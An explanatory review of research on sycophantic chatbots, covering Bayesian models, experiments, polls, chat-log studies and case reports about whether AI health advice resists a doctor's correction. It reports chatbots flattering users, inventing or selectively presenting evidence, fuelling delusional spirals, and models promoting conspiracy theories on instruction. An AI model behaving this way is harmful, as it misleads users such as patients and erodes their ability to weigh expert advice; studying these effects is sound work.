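On average, users learn nothing from a sycophantic chatbot's examples. Bayes' rule divides by the probability the user assigned to the example before seeing it. Because users choose their guesses in proportion to their beliefs, the chatbot produces each example with exactly that probability. The two probabilities cancel in the average, which therefore equals the user's original belief.

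Individual users' beliefs still change. Suppose 100 parents each think it 20% likely that their child needs antibiotics, so about 20 tell the chatbot that their child needs them and 80 tell it that their child doesn't. If the chatbot keeps giving each parent examples that fit what they said, about 20 will become almost certain that their child needs antibiotics and 80 almost certain that their child doesn't. Hardly any parent is still unsure, although the average belief is still 20%.

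Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
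|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot that wasn't told how to choose number sequences was about as bad at helping people find the rule as one told to confirm their guesses. Another version, told to flatter participants but not how to choose sequences, led 11.8% of them to the rule. A chatbot can confirm a guess with 8-10-12 without saying anything false, because those numbers do obey the rule, but participants were harmed by not seeing other examples.

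The difference in discovery between random and freely chosen sequences is large and clear, but the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. More people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who got confirming sequences), though too few to explain the gap in discovery. The experiment can't show that the unmodified chatbot was trying to please anyone. It may have continued 2-4-6 in the most obvious way, which happened to match what most people had guessed. The task took about five minutes, with nothing at stake.

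#### What if the user knows?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

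This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With one that was always sycophantic, it happened half the time, because the user's first stated opinion, which was as likely to be wrong as right, set the direction of the rest of the conversation. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies did measurably worse than an impartial one. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled users, but less often, because its errors didn't reinforce what users already believed.

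Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they forbade the chatbot to invent anything, so it could only choose which true evidence to report. Second, they told users that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let them work out how much from its replies. Each remedy reduced the problem without ending it. Informed users were most at risk from moderately sycophantic chatbots, because they noticed when a chatbot was sycophantic most of the time and discounted its replies. When the researchers combined the remedies, informed users were more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

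The model includes no doctor, but the effect of adding one is easy to calculate. Each reply multiplies or divides a trusting user's odds by 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%), so a user who starts at 50% reaches 99% once the replies supporting the falsehood outnumber the others by 12. If a doctor divided the odds by 10, as in the ear-infection example, six agreeable replies would cancel her correction. A real parent would probably not have such a long conversation about an earache, and might look elsewhere or see the girl get better in the meantime. The simulation leaves out such outside evidence, so its rates aren't predictions about real users.

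### Whether the chatbot gives way

These models assume that the chatbot will side with the user. How often real chatbots do so depends on the test. *MedPRESS* (2026) reports that in early research from 2023, chatbots reversed 46% of their answers after simple challenges such as "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17%. Those chatbots are now very old.

A later test, SycEval, used mathematical and medical questions. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) reports that 58% of responses in that test were sycophantic, but that models abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one in only 15% of cases, so most of the sycophantic responses did not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) notes that SycEval also found more sycophancy when the user's false claim appeared in the first question than when the user raised it later. If the same is true for the parent, opening a new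 conversation with "she needs antibiotics but the doctor refused" would be riskier than continuing the old one.

Models can accept a user's false belief even when it involves a disease that doesn't exist. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models diagnose a simulated patient who expressed false beliefs of varying strength. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 ranked the right diagnosis first, then within one turn replaced it with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. They chose that case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are better at resisting false beliefs, although models that reason at length before answering may produce reasoning that leads them to accept the user's mistake.

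In most of these tests the user disputes the chatbot's own answer. In the parent's case, the chatbot's first answer was wrong and it was the doctor who disputed it. A sycophantic chatbot would reinforce whichever view the parent was already leaning towards. It might defend antibiotics if the parent sounds annoyed with the doctor, or stop recommending them if the parent sounds convinced by her.

A chatbot should sometimes change its answer, too. If the parent types that the doctor has looked at the eardrum and found a mild infection, the chatbot has better evidence than it had the night before. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models treat what users believe as evidence and give it more weight than it deserves. It also found that this tendency and useful updating rely on partly overlapping components inside the model, so training a chatbot to keep its answer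 when users disagree could make it worse at using the doctor's finding.

### What agreement does to users

The largest experiments on how sycophancy affects people concern personal conflicts rather than factual questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

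Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose actions the AI endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more, and their stated likelihood of asking it again was 13% higher.

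The experiments had no neutral AI, so the gap could exist because endorsement made people surer, criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral version was hard to create because people often read neutral replies as approval. They also measured only whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

This is still the best evidence that people go back to the chatbot, because it suggests which people would. If users are more willing to return to an adviser that agreed with them, they will tend to seek their second opinion from a source that has already taken their side. In another experiment, participants rated the same text as less trustworthy when they thought an AI had written it, but the endorsement changed their views just as much. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". Its agreement also had a stronger effect on those who thought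 their adviser more objective, which is the second mistake in the odds example.

Cheng's participants were judging their own behaviour, so they had a reason to welcome an excuse. A parent has less pride at stake over an ear infection, though one who has just argued with a doctor may have some. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, users also gave high ratings to a chatbot that never openly challenged them.

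### An adviser that is always wrong

Going back to a chatbot would do less harm if people noticed when it was unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

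The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In some versions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they never did. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
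|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** unsure participants, told the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2:** unsure participants, not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3:** confident and correct participants, told | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| **Experiment 3:** confident and correct participants, not told | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| **Experiment 4:** confident participants, told, LLM adviser | 90% | 55% | not tested |
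| **Experiment 4:** confident participants, told, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students, and the adviser was GPT-4.5. Participants were least sure about the last question, so it is not surprising that they changed their minds. But when they got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was, surprisingly, as persuasive as one that had always been right.

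The third experiment, with 420 students, made it harder for the adviser to persuade people. Participants had already answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had learned the correct answers to earlier questions, 67% followed an adviser that had been right before, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, 48% followed an adviser that had always been wrong and 38% followed one that had always been right, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Random switching would have led only about 3% to the adviser's answer.

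Some participants in this experiment saw only a one-line hint from the AI, such as "The correct answer is A". Of these, 17% followed the last hint, compared with 42% who followed the adviser after a conversation. Among hint-only participants who learned the answers, 25% followed a hint from a source that had been right before, compared with 6% when the source had been wrong. Track record had a broadly similar effect with and without conversation, so Jones and colleagues think people mainly learn whether a source's recommendations are reliable, as they might with a weather forecast, and don't need to build a relationship with it.

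#### People as advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other members of the public as advisers to 263 people. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%. GPT-5 was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but a perfect record hardly helped the human advisers.

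These advisers are a poor guide to how a doctor would do. They had no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. People probably gave them little credit for a correct conclusion when the explanation was poor. The advisers were clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth (65% of people persuaded) than for a falsehood (33%). The LLM may lack this advantage, since the gap between its figures (78% and 63%) could be due to chance.

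#### Noticing an error without distrusting the source

Participants had some ability to detect false arguments. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, they accepted the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But those who had resisted several falsehoods were no more wary in the last conversation. They seem to have doubted the argument without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice.

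The adviser did not become steadily more persuasive over repeated conversations. People's reliance on it started high and stayed high unless feedback reduced it. This is some evidence against the idea that people gradually come to trust a chatbot through use, but five short conversations in one sitting are very different from months of daily questions.

People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but knowing more about the subject did not measurably protect people. An adviser that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to succeed, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, while GPT-4.5 did so in 40%.

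#### The doctor as feedback

For the parent, the doctor's advice is a kind of feedback on the chatbot, but weaker than the feedback in these experiments. Participants had no reason to doubt the answers shown on the screen, but the parent has to decide whether the doctor is right before concluding that the chatbot made a mistake. Even then, it would be only one mistake, and in the first experiment, advisers who had been wrong in two conversations out of four still persuaded 80% of people who were unsure.

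The girl's recovery won't settle who was right either. If she takes antibiotics and feels better in three days, the chatbot will seem to have been right, though she would probably have recovered without them. If she waits and gets better, the parent has some evidence that the doctor was right. But if she waits and is still in pain on the third day, the chatbot will seem right, even though waiting was reasonable.

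Participants in Jones's experiments had less reason to be careful than a parent does, because they had no stake in the answers and earned nothing for getting them right. The advisers were also told to mislead them, whereas an ordinary chatbot would be right about most things. The 48% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many corrected patients a chatbot would persuade again. The participants had also reached their correct beliefs through their own reasoning, and nobody tested whether a belief that comes from a doctor is easier or harder to change.

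### A month of checking the news with an AI

People who use a chatbot for long enough may learn to judge claims for themselves, and so depend less on its second opinion. To look for such learning, Rani and colleagues asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions two weeks apart. Participants first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a system based on GPT-4o that argued for the correct answer, and finally judged new items alone.

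People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had the AI's help. When their first judgment was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But the study found no lasting improvement in how well they did on their own. Their accuracy before any help was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first. The interval ran from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so this is not clear evidence of a decline.

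Accuracy fell more steeply in the judgments people made alone just after using the AI. It was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Since accuracy before the AI's help had not clearly fallen, Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the drop. They had no group that did the same task for a month without an AI, so they can't separate the AI's effect from boredom with a repetitive study.

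Phrases in which participants agreed with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% by the researchers' measure, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Agreeing more was sensible here, because the researchers had removed the items the AI got wrong before they began the study. Eighteen participants started out sceptical and grew more confident that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes. One of them complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, but by the last session credited it with teaching them to check several sources.

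## Surveys, usage records and case reports

In the experiments, researchers decided what people read and when someone corrected it. Polls, chat records and accounts of individual patients cover some of the decisions people make for themselves about whether to ask a chatbot, whether to see a doctor, and which to believe. They can't show that a chatbot's explanation is harder to correct than a leaflet's, because nobody assigned people to read one or the other. The evidence below also concerns health, so it may not show how people treat advice from other experts, such as lawyers.

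### How many people ask both a chatbot and a doctor

About a third of American adults ask chatbots about health. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar figure, 34%, from a June survey of 3,488 adults.

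The parent with the earache question belongs to a smaller group of people who ask a chatbot and then see a doctor. In KFF's poll, 29% of adults had asked AI about their physical health, and 58% of those, or about 17% of all adults, followed up with a doctor or other provider. KFF didn't ask whether the doctor and the AI agreed, so we can't tell from the poll how many of these people heard a correction.

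The other 42% of users did not follow up with a doctor, so no doctor had a chance to correct what the AI had told them. Young users were less likely to follow up. Of adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked without following up, so nearly six in ten users in this age group never consulted a doctor about the matter. Many of them presumably had complaints that didn't need a doctor.

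Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, describe a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a healthcare visit. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. Its partner in the survey, West Health (2026), estimates that just over 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about nine million. The survey also can't show how many of the skipped visits would have been useful.

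People often go back to a chatbot after an appointment. In the Gallup survey, 56% of recent users had used AI to do their own research after seeing a doctor, compared with 59% who had done so beforehand. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of all adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. These figures don't show whether the chatbot then persuades people again. Someone who asks what "otitis media" means, for example, isn't questioning the diagnosis. The 21% of Gallup's recent users who turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past seem more likely to want a different answer.

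### Trust, checking and acting against advice

Polls differ on how far users trust what chatbots tell them. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. In Gallup's poll, 33% of recent users trusted AI's accuracy and 34% distrusted it. Wording probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. KFF counted people who trusted AI "a fair amount", while Gallup offered a neutral answer that a third of users chose. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, so the difference between users and non-users doesn't show that using a chatbot builds trust.

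Only 4% of Gallup's recent users strongly trusted the AI's accuracy, but 14% had skipped a visit because of its advice, so at least one user in ten skipped a visit without strongly trusting the AI. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also often followed an adviser they rated as unreliable. Convenience may matter more than trust. According to Pew Research Center, most people who get health information from chatbots don't rate it as highly accurate, but many find it highly convenient and very easy to understand. In KFF's poll, 65% of users named speed as a major reason for asking AI, and 18% named a belief that it was as reliable as a health care provider.

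Pew Research Center (2026) reported in April that 54% of Americans find it at least somewhat difficult to know which health information to trust when sources conflict. The question covered conflicts between any sources, such as two websites or a website and a doctor.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 crowd workers, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. About 19% of the chatbot users had checked what it told them, and 48% had followed its advice. Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The lower rate of following advice doesn't fit a picture of blind trust. With so few users, the true share who checked could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 31%, and the share who followed the advice from 36% to 61%. The survey also came out in March 2025, when fewer people used chatbots for health information.

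A later KFF poll likewise found that few AI users check health information with a doctor or another source, and that most feel able to tell what is true. This can be consistent with the finding that 58% followed up with a doctor, because a person who checks one answer in ten may remember following up during the year without checking regularly.

Only one of these surveys asked about acting against a doctor's advice. EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to ChatGPT for health advice, but trust remains nascent* reports a survey of 803 Americans by Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, in which 20% said they follow ChatGPT's advice over their own doctor's recommendations. That figure is probably too high for the general public, because Tebra's respondents look more like chatbot users than like a cross-section of Americans. In the same survey, 55% said they use ChatGPT to understand a diagnosis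 after an appointment. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of all adults use any chatbot for this, which works out at about 65% of those who use chatbots for health. The 20% could also include anything from buying a different cough syrup once to refusing an operation.

### What doctors see

Doctors are much more likely to name social media than AI chatbots as the biggest source of medical misinformation. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reported in August on a survey by the Physicians Foundation, a non-profit organisation. The foundation questioned over 1,000 doctors in March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation*. Of those surveyed, 48% named social media and 3% named AI chatbots.

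| Source | Doctors who said it often spreads medical misinformation |
|---|---|
| Social media | 85% |
| Word of mouth | 74% |
| Influencers | 74% |
| News coverage | 58% |
| Search engines | 57% |
| AI | about 33% |

TechTarget's full headline adds that AI "isn't behind" the rise in misinformation, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. Another 49% of the doctors said AI sometimes contributes, so about eight in ten see it as at least an occasional source. Some of the misinformation they attribute to search engines may also come from the AI summaries that now appear above the links.

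Doctors can only count the AI use they know about. The medical booking company Zocdoc commissioned a survey of 1,186 patients in February 2026, and HealthExec reports that one in five had tried to hide their use of AI from a doctor, mostly for fear of being judged. But even a perfect count of where false beliefs come from wouldn't show which are hardest to correct. Chatbots could cause only a few of the false beliefs a doctor sees, including the hardest to correct, or they could cause many that she can correct quickly.

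In the Physicians Foundation survey, 95% of doctors felt at least somewhat confident that they could identify and correct misinformation. But a third were not confident that they had enough time to deal with it in an appointment, and only 14% were very confident that they did.

Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, asked doctors specifically about AI. Of 393 doctors in Saudi Arabia, 262 had seen a patient in the past six months who had looked for health information with an AI tool. Among those 262:

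- 21% said patients bring such information always or frequently, and 55% said sometimes.
- 79% spend more time with these patients.
- 66% find that patients' use of AI makes clinical decisions harder.
- 76% discuss the AI's information with the patient.

The researchers distributed the questionnaire through WhatsApp, LinkedIn and similar channels and asked doctors to pass it on, so doctors with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. A longer appointment could mean that the patient argued or had better questions. All 393 doctors also chose from a list of risks that AI poses to patients who diagnose themselves. Only 17% picked overconfidence in AI's recommendations, compared with 23% for anxiety and 30% for incorrect self-diagnosis.

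Few patients report a hostile reaction from their doctor. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 58% of the 524 people who recalled bringing up AI information about their symptoms said the doctor was positive and offered to go through it with them, while 8% described a dismissive or defensive reaction. Patients who expected a bad reaction may have kept quiet, so these figures probably overstate how well doctors respond. One man with stomach cancer, quoted in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, said his doctor had thrown the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him.

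These surveys record how often patients arrive with an AI's explanation, but not how often they still believe it after the doctor has explained why it is wrong.

### Do patients who use AI trust their doctors more?

*Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, October 2026) presented new research as a reason for clinics to stop discouraging patients from using AI. In that research, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed another 546. Everyone in both groups used AI for health questions, so the study can't show that AI users trust their doctors more than non-users do.

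Ding and Wang found that users who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also trusted doctors more, with a correlation of .49. They propose that this is because the doctor looks right when the AI reaches the same conclusion, and her advice is easier to accept when the AI explains her reasoning.

The first reason applies only when the chatbot agrees with the doctor, and disagreement may well lower trust if agreement raises it. The second reason is more encouraging. Several interviewees said that appointments were too short for a proper explanation and that AI filled in what the doctor had left out. Some had suspected doctors of prescribing too much, and became less suspicious once they understood why they needed a treatment. The parent could likewise ask a chatbot why a doctor might wait before giving antibiotics for a mild ear infection.

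The survey only weakly supports either explanation. Its measures were all positively correlated with one another (.44 to .63), which could be partly because some people give high ratings to everything. Ding and Wang collected all the answers at one time and did not adjust for age, education or health. The AI conversation and the doctor's appointment did not have to concern the same illness.

Most disagreements described in the interviews were minor, over the choice of a medicine or its cost, and people usually responded by asking questions or seeing another doctor. Many hid that their questions came from an AI. One person with recurring gum disease learned from a chatbot that rinsing out the infected area might help. The next day the dentist recommended taking the tooth out. The patient, who was afraid of extractions, asked about rinsing instead. The dentist thought this was reasonable and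 agreed to try it, though an observer could count the exchange as a patient resisting an expert.

### What chat records contain

Chat records preserve what people typed, so they don't depend on memory and candour as survey answers do. They suggest that most health conversations are short. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real health conversations containing 25,000 messages from users, or a little over two messages each. In the Chinese hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues examined the conversations from 956 visits and found that 81.5% consisted of a single question and answer. Simulations in which a user talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds therefore describe something unusual. But the same person may have more than one short conversation. The parent might ask one question on the night of the earache and another after seeing the doctor, and researchers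 would see two unrelated chats unless they could link them.

Paruchuri and colleagues also found that users often left out relevant details and sometimes asked leading questions. A leading question, such as "Shouldn't she have antibiotics by now?", can prompt a chatbot to agree with the user.

Researchers need months of each person's conversations to see whether people take a doctor's opinion back to a chatbot. Such data now exist for 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their complete histories for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026). The histories contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers used them to study safety and found that the rate of high-risk health conversations rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. This is surprising because newer models know more medicine, but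 it may partly reflect people bringing more serious problems to models they had come to rely on. Microsoft (2026) has analysed a larger set of over 500,000 health conversations with its Copilot chatbot to describe what people ask.

No study of chat records appears to have counted how often users tell a chatbot that a doctor disagreed with it, or checked whether the chatbot then defends its first answer. Researchers could do both with chat histories donated by users. These histories would still not show what users believed afterwards, because people who have made up their minds usually end the chat without saying what they decided.

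#### Very long conversations

The best-documented cases of beliefs that developed in conversation with a chatbot come from people who were reportedly harmed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 cases involved invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

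The researchers had an LLM label every message. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. It also found claims that the user or the user's ideas had great significance, such as that an idea could be worth billions, in 37.5% of the chatbots' messages. When users raised evidence against their own theories, the chatbots sometimes explained it away. These percentages are approximate, since the LLM's labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 78% of the time in a check of 560 messages.

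Conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot made a grand claim or presented itself as conscious. Such messages might keep people talking, but it is equally possible that people who are already absorbed both provoke these messages and talk for longer. Moore and colleagues labelled what people wrote but didn't measure how strongly they believed it, so the logs can't show whether belief rose step by step.

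The chat logs also can't show that chatbots make beliefs resistant to correction. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they had already selected for resistance. But many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and someone who joins such a group has usually stopped believing at least part of what the chatbot told them. It would be very useful to know what changed their minds, but that may have happened outside the chat.

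The problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 excerpts from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. The test measures how a chatbot responds to a person already deep in a delusion, not how likely it is to lead someone into one.

### Three patients with two answers

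Individual cases can show the order of events, which polls and most chat records leave out. The three cases below come from two medical journal articles and a hospital's website. In the first, the doctor was right. In the second, the chatbot's suggestion held up better than the doctor's. In the third, the patient brought up a treatment that didn't suit him.

A patient in South Korea described their symptoms to ChatGPT and received a different diagnosis from the one their psychiatrist had made. The patient went to a second psychiatrist, angry, and said they could no longer trust the first. The first psychiatrist's diagnosis turned out to be correct. ChatGPT had got it wrong because the patient had told it only about the symptoms they acknowledged. The second psychiatrist's account, reported in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026),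 does not mention whether the patient ever accepted the first psychiatrist's diagnosis or, if so, what persuaded them.

Like the doctor who looked into the girl's ear, the first psychiatrist had evidence that the chatbot lacked.

**Shingles without a rash.** One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a spreading pain, and an AI suggested that it could be shingles, a viral infection of the nerves that usually causes a rash. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor settled the matter by confirming that shingles could cause this kind of pain, and the patient turned out to have no breast disease. The patient lost some trust in the first doctor but not in medicine generally, and went on to be treated. The first doctor's advice may still have been sensible, because a breast examination could have found something more dangerous than shingles.

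**Bladder stones in New York.** *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) recounts a case from Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urologist at Mount Sinai. A man with large bladder stones and a badly obstructed prostate was due to have surgery for both. After a trip to the emergency department, he researched his condition with AI and came back wanting to discuss prostate artery embolization, which shrinks the prostate by blocking its blood supply. Ramaswamy would never have recommended it to him, because it would have left some of his problems untreated. The man had only asked about an alternative, not refused the surgery, and Sim doesn't report which treatment he had.

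Ramaswamy now tries to anticipate what a chatbot might have told his patients and raises it himself. The girl's doctor could do the same with the point about infection spreading to the bone.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, said that patients had cited chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol drugs that could save their lives. Others respond to his recommendations with "Let me go ask AI." These patients seem to have stuck with a chatbot's account over a doctor's, but Goldman describes them too generally to show what the chatbots wrote, whether the patients had wanted to stop the drugs anyway, or how many started taking them again.

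#### Why cases can't show how often it happens

Case reports can't show how often patients side with a chatbot against a correct doctor. They describe a few patients who did, but they don't estimate how many patients heard a correct doctor contradict a chatbot. Twenty published cases could come from 100 such disagreements, a rate of 20%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.02%.

Published cases are also unusual. Kim and colleagues asked psychiatrists for a "memorable" experience with AI, and a patient who accepts the diagnosis is not memorable. Journalists and support groups hear from people whose lives went badly wrong. The Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. These two figures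 do not give a rate of harm, because most people who are harmed never contact the project and most people who ask about health never have a conversation of the kind it records.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. The Korean patient trusted a chatbot over a psychiatrist who was right, and the shingles case shows that a patient may be right to take a chatbot's suggestion to a second doctor.

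## Trials of designs that make chatbot explanations easier to correct

Researchers have tested many changes to what chatbots write, or to how people use them, that could make a false explanation less damaging or easier for a doctor to correct. Nearly all the trials measured how much people believed an AI at first, not what happened when someone later corrected it, so the results below concern initial belief unless stated otherwise. If a false explanation is less convincing, the doctor has less to correct, but the belief that remains may be just as hard to change.

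### Telling the model to be truthful

The simplest design is an extra instruction to the model. In their third experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues again told GPT-4o to argue for or against a theory, but added that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Among the 818 participants, arguments for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than the 11.9 points for the ordinary GPT-4o in the previous experiment and the 13.6 for the version without safeguards. Arguments against a theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The experiments recruited participants separately, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but the difference is large.

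The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended by arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it was about 64% as persuasive as the ordinary GPT-4o. On these figures, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the improvement, although the paper's discussion attributes most of it to the model changing sides.

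The model could still mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points. A chatbot under the same instruction could tell a parent that bacteria grow behind the eardrum, that infection can spread to the bone and that antibiotics kill bacteria, but leave out that most mild infections clear up without antibiotics.

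The instruction to be truthful is also designed for a model that someone has told to mislead. The parent's chatbot was mistaken, so the instruction would help only if the chatbot could detect the mistake.

#### Differences between models

Developers can also build this restraint into a model. In the fourth experiment, four models were told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, and they behaved very differently from one another.

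| Model | Promoted the theory as instructed | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and refused to take part in others. Claude raised belief the most, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, so counting falsehoods is a poor way to judge how misleading a model is. These results may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced all four.

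A model that refuses to promote false theories has to identify which theories are false. That was easy here because an automated fact-check rated only 2% of the participants' theories as true. It would be harder for medical questions on which doctors disagree.

### Showing doubt

LLMs usually make statements without expressing uncertainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this partly to training, because human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. Readers take an unqualified statement as a confident one, so if a model expressed uncertainty, they might rely on it less when it is likely to be wrong.

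The results depend on how the chatbot's uncertainty is displayed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. A single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. A third display, which marked uncertain relations within the answer, also lowered their confidence, but it led them to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the displayed uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

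*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other changes on logic and estimation problems: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews trials of this kind and reports that simple, permanent disclaimers can be effective. Highlighting words or only implying the answer reduced reliance on wrong advice, but often took people more time and didn't reliably help them tell good advice from bad. Disclaimers may stop working once people have seen them every day for months.

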